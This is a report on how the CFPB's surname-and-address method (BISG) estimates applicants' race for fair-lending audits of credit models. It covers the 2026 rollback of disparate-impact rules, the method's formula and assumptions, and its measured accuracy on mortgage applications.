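# Inferring race to audit credit models: how well the CFPB's surname-and-address method transfers to machine-learning lenders

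## Why auditors of credit models have to infer race, and where the law stands

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) is a statistical method that estimates a person's race or ethnicity from their surname and home address. In American consumer finance, it is mainly used in fair-lending audits, which check whether a lender approves or prices credit differently for different racial groups. Auditors need the estimate because most lenders outside the mortgage market have no record of their applicants' race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that has overseen the main rules on credit discrimination since 2011, used BISG to examine lenders, and in 2014 it published figures on the method's accuracy for mortgage applicants. Some lenders have since moved from simple scorecards to machine-learning models, which find patterns in large numbers of facts about each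 applicant. It is an open question whether the method and its published error rates are still adequate for auditing those lenders.

### The bar on asking

Race is missing from loan files because of civil rights law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status in any aspect of a credit transaction, and Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds in 1976. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. The CFPB took them over through its *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), which imposed no new substantive obligations. Section 1002.5(b) generally forbids creditors to ask about an applicant's race, so that they cannot act on it. Without that information, neither lenders nor their regulators can simply compare approval rates by race.

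Mortgages are the main exception. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975, as amended in 1989, requires most mortgage lenders to ask applicants for their race and ethnicity and report the answers to the government. If someone applying in person declines to answer, the lender records a guess based on appearance or surname. Estimates of race can therefore be checked against a large file of reported race for mortgages, but not for car loans, credit cards or personal loans.

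Regulation B also lets a lender ask about race for a "self-test", a study the lender runs to check its own compliance. Self-tests are voluntary, so this exception gives an outside auditor no race data if the lender has not run one.

Small-business loans are due to become another exception. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to collect data on applications from small businesses, including the race, sex and ethnicity of the principal owners. The CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) narrowed the agency's rule under that section. It took effect on 30 June 2026 and requires compliance from 1 January 2028. In its summary, the agency announced changes to which lenders and loans the rule covers and to "certain data points", without naming race among them. Because Congress imposed the requirement to collect owners' race,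 a change to the agency's list of data points would not by itself repeal it. The data could eventually give auditors a second source of reported race, though for business owners rather than ordinary consumers.

### What an audit measures

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute such as race, as when a loan officer demands extra documents from Black applicants or a lender feeds race into its model. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, whatever the lender intended. Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B described disparate impact under the name "effects test". According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule that deleted the test, a practice with a disproportionately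 negative effect on a protected group could violate the Act unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means.

An auditor can measure a disparity in approvals by the approval gap, which is the difference between two groups' approval rates, or by the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate divided by the comparison group's. If a model approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 225 of 500 Black applicants, the rates are 60% and 45%, so the gap is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. Auditors commonly treat a ratio under 0.8, a threshold borrowed from federal guidelines on hiring, as a reason to look further but not as proof of a violation. The two measures can give different impressions of how severe a disparity is. Approval rates of 95% and 80% also have a 15-point gap, but their ratio is 0.84, while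 rates of 20% and 5% have the same gap and a ratio of 0.25.

Suppose the lender's analysts build another model that predicts default about as well and approves 59% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The gap falls to 9 points and the ratio rises to 0.85. The new model is a less discriminatory alternative because it serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Under the effects test, its existence could make the original model unlawful even though it had a sound business purpose.

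Every figure here depends on knowing each applicant's race, which a car lender or a card issuer does not have on file. Its records show 1,500 applications and 825 approvals, but not which 500 applicants are Black. An auditor has to estimate race, and errors in the estimates affect the gap, the ratio and possibly the choice between the two models.

### Two things called "proxy"

Lawyers and statisticians in this field use "proxy" for two things. In this report, a race proxy is the inferred probability or label that an auditor uses in place of reported race. The auditor attaches it to applications to study the lender's decisions, and it plays no part in them. A race-correlated feature is an input to the credit model that carries information about race, whether or not anyone intended it to. A ZIP code is the standard example, since American neighbourhoods are segregated enough for an address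 to reveal a good deal about race.

The two senses of "proxy" are easy to confuse because the same information can be a proxy in either sense. BISG uses an applicant's address to help estimate race for an audit, but using that address as a model input can also bring race into the lending decision. Both senses appear in the 2026 rule. Commenters asked the CFPB about "proxy analysis", meaning the auditor's estimate, while the new official commentary restricts criteria that "function as proxies", meaning model inputs and other lending criteria.

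### How the CFPB used inferred race

From the early 2010s the CFPB used race proxies both in examining lenders and in enforcement. The best-known use was in indirect auto lending, where a car dealer arranges the loan and may add a markup to the interest rate the lender quotes. Examiners estimated each borrower's race from the name and address in the loan file, then tested whether minority borrowers paid larger markups. In March 2013 the agency warned auto lenders in a bulletin that they could be liable for such differences, and later that year it and the Justice Department settled a case against the auto lender Ally. Congress revoked the bulletin in 2018.

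Disparate impact made this kind of evidence powerful. A regulator who can show a sizeable gap does not need to prove a motive, because the gap is the first element of the claim and the lender then has to justify the practice. Critics thought this invited overreach. In comments on the 2026 rule, one industry group cited the CFPB's allegations against auto lenders as an example of regulators abusing the doctrine.

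### The rule of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published its final rule withdrawing disparate impact from Regulation B, and the change took effect on 21 July. The rule followed an April 2025 executive order in which the President told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB replaced the sentence in the regulation that had supported the effects test since 1977 with a statement that the Act does not provide for such a test. It also replaced the old commentary with a passage headed "Disparate treatment", under which neutral criteria remain unlawful if they stand in for a protected characteristic and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals".

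Under the intent requirement, a manager who selects ZIP codes to keep out Black applicants still breaks the law. But a machine-learning lender's training algorithm may give weight to a race-correlated feature only because it helps predict default, without anyone at the lender intending or noticing the racial effect. That case appears to fall outside the Act as the CFPB now reads it. Opponents of the rule argued in their comments that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The agency answered that neutral policies can still violate the Act if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination, and that disparate-impact liability could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit.

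Some of the rule's supporters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still use proxy analysis, which estimates applicants' race, to assess the makeup of their applicant pools and evaluate their compliance with ECOA. One industry commenter said lenders would need to do so anyway because other federal and state laws still impose disparate-impact liability. The CFPB declined to add anything, so the rule neither expressly permits proxy analysis nor forbids it. The agency wrote that the necessary guidance on ECOA compliance would "likely be too nuanced and detailed" for a regulation, and that it had neither the authority nor the expertise to instruct lenders on the other laws.

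That leaves lenders uncertain, because elsewhere in the same document the CFPB is wary of this sort of review. Its constitutional argument objects that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims are "compelled to conduct fair lending analyses" that take account of protected status and may lead them to change unintended outcomes. The agency mainly objects to balancing, which means treating similar applicants differently to even out the results. Estimating race after the decisions to calculate a gap does not by itself treat any applicant differently. Choosing a new model because it narrows the gap is easier to attack on the agency's reasoning, and a search for a less discriminatory alternative ends in that choice. A lender could argue in defence that the new model applies the same criteria to everybody and does not use race, but the CFPB did not settle the matter.

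The agency also did not settle how much a measured gap proves under the standard that remains. Industry commenters asked it to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish disparate treatment, but it left that question to the courts. One industry commenter accepted that some parts of a disparate-impact case could have evidentiary value in a case about intent. An estimated gap may therefore still help a plaintiff, though a federal regulator can no longer start an ECOA case based on the gap alone.

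### The argument over the statute

The legal dispute is largely about the phrase "on the basis of" in ECOA, which makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race. The CFPB reads the phrase as a ban on intentional discrimination only. It relies on *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court gave central importance to that Act's ban on conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling, because those words refer to results. The agency argues that ECOA has no such words and that the Federal Reserve Board adopted the effects test in 1977 based only on congressional committee reports.

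The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a non-profit civil rights organisation, makes the opposing case in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and Congress drafted ECOA with *Griggs* in mind. A 1976 Senate report confirms that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. NFHA adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

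*Inclusive Communities* also contains the most difficult precedent for the CFPB. The Court read a second provision of the Fair Housing Act, section 805(a), to allow disparate-impact claims. That section bans discrimination in home lending and, like ECOA, has no language about results. The CFPB replies that section 805 includes an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, whereas ECOA's exemptions only excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment. The distinction is reasonable, but the Court said little about why section 805(a) covers effects, so it is hard to know how much its reading depended on the exemption.

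Lower courts have given limited support to disparate-impact claims under ECOA, despite fifty years of practice. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the Act authorises such claims, both with limited discussion, and a higher court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more assumed that the Act authorises them without deciding the question.

Judges are now considering the question in two lawsuits. NFHA sued in Washington DC on 27 May 2026 together with Rise Economy, a Californian non-profit, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that test lenders' decisions and models for discrimination. The companies allege that they have already lost work as lenders cut back on fair-lending analysis. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule is in force while the case proceeds. Judge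 Beryl Howell's timetable for written arguments runs to 12 January 2027, and no ruling has been reported as of early December 2026. The blog predicts that the loser will appeal and that the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority "may well rule" that ECOA does not cover disparate impact.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the other suit on 29 October 2026, in the federal district court in Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) is one of the organisations representing them. Its *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) describes a challenge to the same three parts of the rule: disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. Appeals from Massachusetts and Washington go to different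 circuits, so the two cases could produce conflicting rulings.

### What survives

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many lenders that are not banks, has adopted the CFPB's position. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it would bring no more claims based on disparate impact or "unfair discrimination", according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). It will still pursue disparate treatment under ECOA. The FTC was blunter than the CFPB about measurement, saying that disparate-impact analysis would require "race-based analysis of outcomes, which is pernicious". But according to the FTC's *Disparate Impact Policy Statement*, the policy does not bind the public or displace other federal, state or local laws.

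Disparate-impact claims can still be brought under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court found that the statute allows them and an agency cannot remove them by regulation. They can also be brought under state fair-lending laws that recognise them. LexBlog's *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026) predicts that lenders will keep testing for disparate impact under these laws while shifting their ECOA work towards disparate treatment and discriminatory stand-ins for race. In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in lending and other fields (NFHA, 2026).

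The surviving federal doctrine applies mainly to housing, where auditors least need to estimate race because mortgage lenders already collect it. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, the legal reasons to estimate race now come mostly from the states, from private plaintiffs who still argue that ECOA covers disparate impact, and from the need for evidence in cases about intent.

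## How BISG turns a surname and an address into race probabilities

BISG began in health research. American health plans wanted to check whether members of different races received equal care, but like lenders they often had no record of members' race. Researchers usually guessed it from either a surname or an address. Each is weak evidence by itself, since many Black and white Americans share surnames such as Smith, and an address is little help in a mixed neighbourhood. *A New Method for Estimating Race/Ethnicity and Associated Disparities* (Elliott, Fremont and colleagues, 2008) combined the two and tested the result on almost two million members of a national health plan who had reported their own race. A year later, *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (Elliott, Morrison and colleagues, 2009) added a new census list that gives the racial makeup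 of each common surname.

The CFPB adopted this second version. Some other regulators used simpler tools. In 2014, for example, the Federal Reserve still used a census list of Spanish surnames to identify Hispanic car-loan borrowers.

### The seven steps

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the procedure in seven steps.

1. Clean the surname by removing special characters and suffixes such as "Jr", and split compound names.
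2. Look the surname up in the census list. The 2014 version used names from the 2000 Census. It held 151,671 surnames, each with at least 100 bearers, and covered about 90% of the population. For a double name such as Smith-Jones, the auditor looks up Smith, and tries Jones only if Smith is not on the list.
3. Read off the race shares for that surname. In the 2000 Census 73% of Smiths were non-Hispanic white, so every Smith starts with a 73% probability of being white.
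4. Put the address into a standard format.
5. Geocode the address, which means finding the census area that contains it. An exact street address leads to a block group, the smallest area the CFPB used. If the block group has no residents, the auditor uses the census tract, the next larger unit. If the software can find only the street name or the ZIP code, the auditor uses the ZIP code area.
6. For each racial or ethnic group, calculate what share of its adult members in the whole country live in that area.
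7. Combine the results of steps 3 and 6 into one probability for each group.

The CFPB had to adjust the census tables before using them this way. To protect privacy, the Census Bureau withheld the count when only two to five people with a surname belonged to a group, so the CFPB divided the remaining people with that surname evenly among the groups whose counts were withheld. The population tables for places also have a "Some Other Race" category that the surname list lacks, so the CFPB reassigned those people to the other groups so that both sources used the same categories.

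### The formula

Step 7 uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is:

p(r | s, g) = p(r | s) × q(g | r) / Σ [ p(r′ | s) × q(g | r′) ]

The vertical bar means "given". The term p(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, from step 3. The term q(g | r) is the share of group r's adults who live in area g, from step 6. The symbol Σ means the sum of the same product over all six groups, with r′ standing for each group in turn. Dividing by that sum makes the six probabilities add up to 100%.

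The term q(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in area g. It is easily confused with the share of the area's residents who belong to the group. The surname shares already reflect that white Americans greatly outnumber Black Americans, so multiplying them by the area's racial makeup would count that difference twice.

*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, LinkedIn, 2024) identifies the formula's one shortcut. An exact calculation would multiply p(r | s) by the share of people with that race and surname who live in the area, such as the share of Black Smiths who live in a given block group. The census tables BISG uses do not contain that number, so BISG substitutes the share of all Black adults who live there. This is correct only if Black Smiths are spread across the country in the same way as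 other Black people.

### A Smith in California

The CFPB illustrates the arithmetic with a Smith in California, using a whole state as the area to keep the numbers simple. Out of a hypothetical million Smiths across the United States, 222,200 are Black. Since 6.03% of the country's Black adults live in California, the estimate is about 13,392 Black Smiths there. The table shows the same calculation for each group, using unrounded population counts.

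| Group | Share of all Smiths | Share of the group's adults who live in California | Expected in California, per million Smiths | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 58,053 | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 13,392 | 16.61% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 4,331 | 5.37% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 2,855 | 3.54% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 1,334 | 1.65% |
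| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 668 | 0.83% |

The expected numbers of Smiths in California add up to 80,633, and dividing the 13,392 expected to be Black by that total gives 16.61%. Knowing that a Smith lives in California therefore lowers the probability that the person is Black from 22.22% to 16.61% and raises the probability that the person is Hispanic from 1.56% to 5.37%.

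The total, 8.06%, is BISG's estimate of the share of all Smiths who live in California. A group's probability rises if more than 8.06% of its adults live there and falls if fewer do. The CFPB instead explains the shift by comparing each group's share with the 11.92% of all American adults who live in California. That comparison gives the right direction for all six groups here, but for a group with 10% of its adults in the state, it would wrongly imply a fall when the probability would rise.

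Knowing a person's block group can change the estimate much more than knowing their state. In a hypothetical block group with 800 Black, 150 white and 50 Hispanic adults, a person named Smith has a 90% probability of being Black. In another with 30 Black, 950 white and 20 Hispanic adults, the probability is 5%.

Location changes the estimate less when the surname is more distinctive. In mock estimates by Badrinarayanan and colleagues, which use ZIP code areas, a person named Diaz has an 81% probability of being Hispanic in Santa Monica and 78% in lower Manhattan. A sufficiently uniform local population can still outweigh the name. For example, a person named Johnson in Aguadilla, Puerto Rico, has an estimated 89% probability of being Hispanic.

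### A probability and not a label

If the method's assumptions hold, about 166 of every 1,000 Smiths in California are Black, but BISG cannot identify which ones. The CFPB used the probabilities directly in its statistics. For example, two applicants who each have a 50% probability of being Black and a 50% probability of being white together add one person to the Black total and one to the white total.

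Some practitioners apply a threshold rule instead. With an 80% cut-off, they count an applicant with an 82% probability of being Black as Black and one with a 53% probability as not Black. The CFPB avoided this rule because it discards information about everyone in the middle of the range and usually undercounts minority applicants.

### When surname and place are not independent

The formula simplifies the calculation by assuming conditional independence, meaning that surname and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race. In the CFPB's example, this assumption fails because Black people named Jones favour a certain neighbourhood more than other Black people and other Joneses do. BISG would then give the Joneses in that neighbourhood too low a probability of being Black.

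The assumption is not strictly true, because families and immigrant communities cluster. It is especially doubtful for broad categories that contain several nationalities. Greengard and Gelman (2024), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, point out that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. BISG uses a single count of Asian adults for each place, whether the surname is Korean or Chinese. The error matters most for surnames that several groups share. Lee is common among Korean, white and Black Americans, so in a Korean neighbourhood BISG will tend to understate the chance that someone named Lee is Asian.

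Greengard and Gelman measured the errors caused by the independence assumption using voter files from Florida and North Carolina, which list each voter's name, address and self-reported race. They calculated the surname and place tables from the same voters whose race they then estimated, so the errors could not come from outdated or mismatched census data. In Florida, BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and in nearly half of all counties it missed at least a quarter of them. It underestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties.

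These errors are large, but the percentages do not apply to an audit because the study used counties and the CFPB uses block groups. The direction of the errors is more worrying, because errors that are mostly in the same direction do not cancel out as the sample grows. Greengard and Gelman's correction requires a table of how often each surname occurs in each place. They took theirs from voter files, and a lender would need comparable data for its applicants.

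### When applicants differ from the population

BISG estimates the racial makeup of residents with a given surname and address, so its probabilities are accurate for a lender's applicants only if those residents are equally likely to apply regardless of race. Suppose BISG gives people with a certain surname and address an even chance of being Black or white, but the white residents are twice as likely to apply for the loan. Only a third of the applicants in that group would be Black, while BISG would put the share at half.

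According to the CFPB, in 2010 Black people made up 12% of American adults but 6% of mortgage applicants, and Hispanic people made up 14% of adults but 7% of applicants. BISG captures part of this difference through the address, since applicants tend to live in whiter areas. But it does not account for which residents of a block group apply. The CFPB suggests that the mismatch between applicants and the population is one reason BISG slightly overestimated the number of minority applicants in the agency's mortgage test. A lender that finds its customers online or among people with short credit histories may attract a different mix of applicants, so BISG's errors may differ in size or direction.

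There is also a small inconsistency in the inputs: the surname list covers people of all ages, while the population tables cover only adults.

### Records that drop out

BISG needs a surname on the list and an address it can place at least within a ZIP code. The CFPB excluded applicants who lacked either one. Its mortgage test began with 216,798 applications and excluded 26,363 of them, or about 12%. Of those, 26,305 had surnames that were not on the list, and the other 58 failed only on the address.

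Elliott and colleagues kept people whose names were not on the surname list. They estimated this group's racial makeup by comparing the list with national population totals, and used the estimate as each person's starting probability. The CFPB said in 2014 that it was still evaluating this approach.

Dropping one applicant in eight would do little harm if unlisted surnames were equally common in every group and applicants with those surnames were as likely to be approved as other applicants. The first condition is doubtful because groups differ in how widely they share surnames. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), the ten most common Hispanic surnames cover 14.2% of Hispanic people, while the top ten white surnames cover 4.4% of white people. An auditor can at least compare approval rates for applicants with listed and unlisted surnames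 without knowing anyone's race.

### Which census files the method uses now

The CFPB has updated its inputs twice since 2014, according to the notes published with its code. In April 2017 examiners moved from the 2000 surname list to the 2010 list, which has 162,253 names. They also kept 5,155 names that were only on the 2000 list, to match as many applicants as possible. In April 2024 they replaced the 2010 population tables for block groups, tracts and ZIP code areas with tables from the 2020 Census. This was still the latest update as of November 2025, so the published method combined 2010 surname data with 2020 population data.

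The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) breaks down 156,621 last names by race and Hispanic origin. The Bureau released the tables in April 2026, so the CFPB's 2024 update does not use them, but an auditor who runs the public code could substitute the new list.

The benefit of a newer surname list would probably be uneven. The U.S. Census Bureau reports that all but one of the fastest-growing surnames among the top 1,000 between 2010 and 2020 were predominantly Asian. Most of these names were already on the older list, and a name can become more common without its racial makeup changing much. Rarer surnames that only recently reached 100 bearers are a bigger problem, because an auditor using the older list has to drop those applicants or guess.

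Switching lists also has drawbacks. The Bureau changed its methods again for 2020, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026), so some differences from the 2010 list don't reflect real changes in the population. It also altered some counts to protect privacy, which left negative numbers in the research version of the files. These alterations matter little for a common surname like Smith, but they could noticeably shift the race shares of a surname with 120 bearers.

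### What BISG leaves out

BISG has only the six categories in the table above. "Hispanic" takes precedence over race, so a Black Hispanic applicant counts as Hispanic, not Black. The categories also don't record national origin, which ECOA protects separately. The surname Ali, for example, is common in South Asia, East Africa and the Middle East. BISG can divide people named Ali among its six groups, but an auditor cannot use it to determine whether a lender treats Pakistani applicants worse than Indian ones. The estimates for American Indians and multiracial people are too weak to identify individuals with any confidence.

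Sex requires a separate method, which uses first name and birth year but not address. The CFPB's *Preventing illegal discrimination in auto lending* describes a Social Security Administration database that counts the boys and girls given each name in each birth year, provided at least five babies of that sex received it. If 900 of the 1,000 babies given a name in a certain year were girls, an applicant with that name and birth year has a 90% probability of being a woman.

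Sex is easier to infer than race because most first names belong almost entirely to one sex. However, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) lists Harley, Emerson and Quinn among the names that men and women use about equally. For an applicant called Quinn, the first name alone is little better than a random guess, although the birth year may help if the name was more popular for one sex at the time.

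ECOA also bans discrimination based on religion. The census does not collect data on religion, so auditors have no census tables by surname or neighbourhood from which to estimate it.

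## Accuracy on mortgage applications, where race is reported

Mortgage lenders collect applicants' race, so anyone with a file of mortgage applications can test BISG by running it on the names and addresses and comparing the results with the race applicants reported. The CFPB published such a test in September 2014, along with its description of the method. Two months later the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a trade group for consumer lenders, published a rival test in which BISG performed considerably worse. Much of the argument since then has confused different kinds of error rate.

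### The CFPB's sample

The CFPB tested BISG on 216,798 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which lenders had supplied under its supervisory powers. It dropped the 12% it could not match, leaving 190,435. Among the remaining applicants, 83% were White, 6.2% Black, 5.8% Hispanic, and 4.5% Asian or Pacific Islander.

The CFPB did not explain how it chose the lenders, so the sample may not be typical of the mortgage market. Reported race is also slightly unreliable, because lenders sometimes guess it when an applicant declines to answer. The CFPB removed applications with no race or ethnicity on file, but guesses could have remained in the data. They would make BISG look slightly more accurate than it is, since a guess based on a surname tends to agree with a method that uses surnames.

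### Totals and rankings

The simplest check is to add up all applicants' probabilities of belonging to a group and compare the total with the number who reported belonging to it. The CFPB also calculated the correlation between these probabilities and reported membership, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Its last measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a group has a higher probability of belonging to it than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

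| Group | Reported applicants | Sum of BISG probabilities | Error in the total | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 151,832 | −4% | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 | +20% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 | +4% | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 | +11% | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Multiracial | 741 | 2,612 | +252% | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 248 | 431 | +74% | 0.06 | 0.68 |

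BISG ranks applicants well for the four largest groups and poorly for the other two.

Combining surname and address helps most with Black applicants, for whom the correlation is 0.40 with the surname alone, 0.58 with the address alone and 0.70 with both. For Hispanic applicants, adding the address to the surname only raises the correlation from 0.78 to 0.81. Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, ran a similar comparison at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. BISG again outperformed the surname, the address and a simpler combination of the two. These results are a good reason to prefer BISG to the older methods, but they don't show whether it is accurate enough for an audit.

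### What an 80% cut-off does

The CFPB also published the number of applicants in each ten-point band of probability, by reported race. These counts are enough to calculate the results of using an 80% threshold.

1,517 applicants had an estimated probability of being Black between 80% and 90%, and 3,693 had one above 90%, so the rule labels 5,210 people as Black. Of these, 4,630 (1,222 + 3,408) had reported that they were Black. The detection rate is the share of a group's reported members whom the rule finds, here 4,630 / 11,871, or 39%. The false discovery rate is the share of labelled people who are not reported members, here 580 / 5,210, or 11%.

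| Group | People labelled as members | Of whom reported members | Detection rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5,210 | 4,630 | 39% | 11% |
| Hispanic | 8,314 | 7,230 | 65% | 13% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 7,411 | 6,290 | 73% | 15% |
| White | 143,432 | 139,517 | 88% | 3% |

The rule undercounts every group in the table, especially Black applicants. It classifies 5,210 applicants as Black, but 11,871 reported being Black, a shortfall of 56%. Summing the probabilities instead overcounts Black applicants by 20%. Although 248 applicants reported being American Indian, the rule labels only six people that way, one of them correctly, so it is useless for this group.

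About 26,000 applicants, or 14% of the sample, do not reach an 80% probability for any group. An auditor who uses the rule has to leave them out or assign them to a group arbitrarily.

Lowering the cut-off to 50% raises the detection rate for Black applicants to 60%, but it also raises the false discovery rate to 27%.

### How an AUC of 0.95 fits with a detection rate of 39%

The same BISG probabilities give an AUC of 0.95 and a detection rate of 39% for Black applicants. The measures differ because the AUC depends only on the order in which BISG ranks people, while the detection rate depends on how many Black applicants have a probability above a set cutoff.

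In the CFPB's sample, 89% of the applicants who were not Black had an estimated probability of being Black below 10%, and 98% had one below 40%. A Black applicant with a probability of 45% therefore ranks above at least 98% of them, which contributes to a high AUC, but the 80% rule counts that applicant as not Black. Most of the 7,241 Black applicants whom the rule misses are in a similar position. Only 1,466 of them had a probability below 10%, as most of the other applicants did.

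A high AUC also does not mean that the probabilities themselves are accurate. Halving every applicant's probability of being Black would not change the order of the applicants, so the AUC would stay at 0.95. But the estimated number of Black applicants would fall from 14,262 to 7,131, and no applicant's probability would reach 80%.

### False positives and false discoveries

"False positive rate" also causes confusion because people use it for two different fractions. The CFPB gives both for Hispanic applicants. The 80% rule wrongly labels 1,084 people as Hispanic. They make up 0.6% of the applicants who were not Hispanic, which is the false positive rate in its usual statistical sense, and 13% of the people the rule labelled as Hispanic, which is the false discovery rate.

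The two fractions have the same numerator, non-Hispanic applicants labeled Hispanic, but very different denominators. There are so many non-Hispanic applicants that even a tiny proportion of them is a noticeable part of the small group labeled Hispanic. The order reverses for the white label. About 12% of minority applicants get that label, but they make up only 3% of everyone who has it.

For an auditor who compares labelled groups, the false discovery rate is usually the more useful of the two because it gives the share of applicants labelled Black who are not Black. However, it transfers less well between lenders. If a lender has half as many Black applicants and the method otherwise performs the same, the false discovery rate rises because there are fewer correct labels relative to wrong ones.

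### Whether the probabilities mean what they say

The CFPB works with the probabilities themselves, so calibration matters most for its method. A proxy is well calibrated if, among people it gives a 30% probability of belonging to a group, 30% do belong to it. The CFPB did not calculate this, but it is easy to check from the CFPB's counts of applicants in each probability band. In the 50% to 60% band, the probabilities of being Black for 1,680 applicants added up to 922, an average of 55%. Only 736 of them, or 44%, had reported being Black.

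| Band of BISG probability | Black: average probability | Black: reported share | Hispanic: average probability | Hispanic: reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10–20% | 14% | 10% | 14% | 9% |
| 20–30% | 25% | 18% | 25% | 20% |
| 30–40% | 35% | 23% | 35% | 27% |
| 40–50% | 45% | 33% | 45% | 41% |
| 50–60% | 55% | 44% | 55% | 47% |
| 60–70% | 65% | 54% | 65% | 57% |
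| 70–80% | 75% | 68% | 75% | 67% |
| 80–90% | 85% | 81% | 86% | 75% |
| 90–100% | 96% | 92% | 97% | 90% |

In all ten bands, BISG overstates the probability that an applicant is Black. Sampling error doesn't explain this, because in a band of 1,680 people it would move the reported share by two or three points, not eleven. In every band, BISG also understates the probability that an applicant is white, most severely in the lowest band, where it predicted 506 white applicants and there were 2,114.

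BISG overestimated the total number of Hispanic applicants by just 4%, but an auditor who checked only that total would miss two larger errors that partly cancel. In the bottom band, BISG expected 1,129 Hispanic applicants and there were 1,677, probably in large part people whose surnames are not typically Hispanic. In the other nine bands combined, it expected 10,387 and there were 9,396.

The pattern for Black applicants fits the CFPB's explanation for its overcounts, that mortgage applicants differ from the general population. In the 50–60% band, BISG implies odds of 922 to 758 that an applicant is Black, but the actual odds were 736 to 944, or 0.64 times as high. Across the eight bands between 10% and 90%, this ratio ranges from 0.58 to 0.72, with no steady trend. This is roughly what would happen if Black residents applied for mortgages about two-thirds as often as other people with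 the same surname in the same area. A single cause of this kind would account for most of the excess, but the pattern doesn't prove it, since the independence assumption and old census data also cause errors.

If that is right, an auditor could correct the probabilities for a similar set of mortgage applicants by multiplying the odds. The correction would not be safe for another product. Where Black residents apply more often than their neighbours, BISG should undercount them instead.

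### The test that AFSA commissioned

AFSA hired the consulting firm Charles River Associates to examine the CFPB's work on car loans. The resulting study, *Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014), tested BISG on a private file of about 292,000 mortgage applications with reported race, using cut-offs of 50% and 80%. It reports "false positives" as a share of the people the proxy labelled, which this report calls the false discovery rate. The table compares its results with rates calculated from the CFPB's band counts.

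| Group and cut-off | Detection rate, CFPB sample | Detection rate, Baines and Courchane | False discovery rate, CFPB sample | False discovery rate, Baines and Courchane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 50% | 60% | 48% | 27% | 44% |
| Black, 80% | 39% | 24% | 11% | 22% |
| Hispanic, 50% | 79% | 72% | 20% | 18% |
| Hispanic, 80% | 65% | 59% | 13% | 13% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander, 50% | 82% | 60% | 20% | 21% |
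| Asian or Pacific Islander, 80% | 73% | 50% | 15% | 14% |
| White, 50% | 96% | 93% | 5% | 9% |
| White, 80% | 88% | 78% | 3% | 6% |

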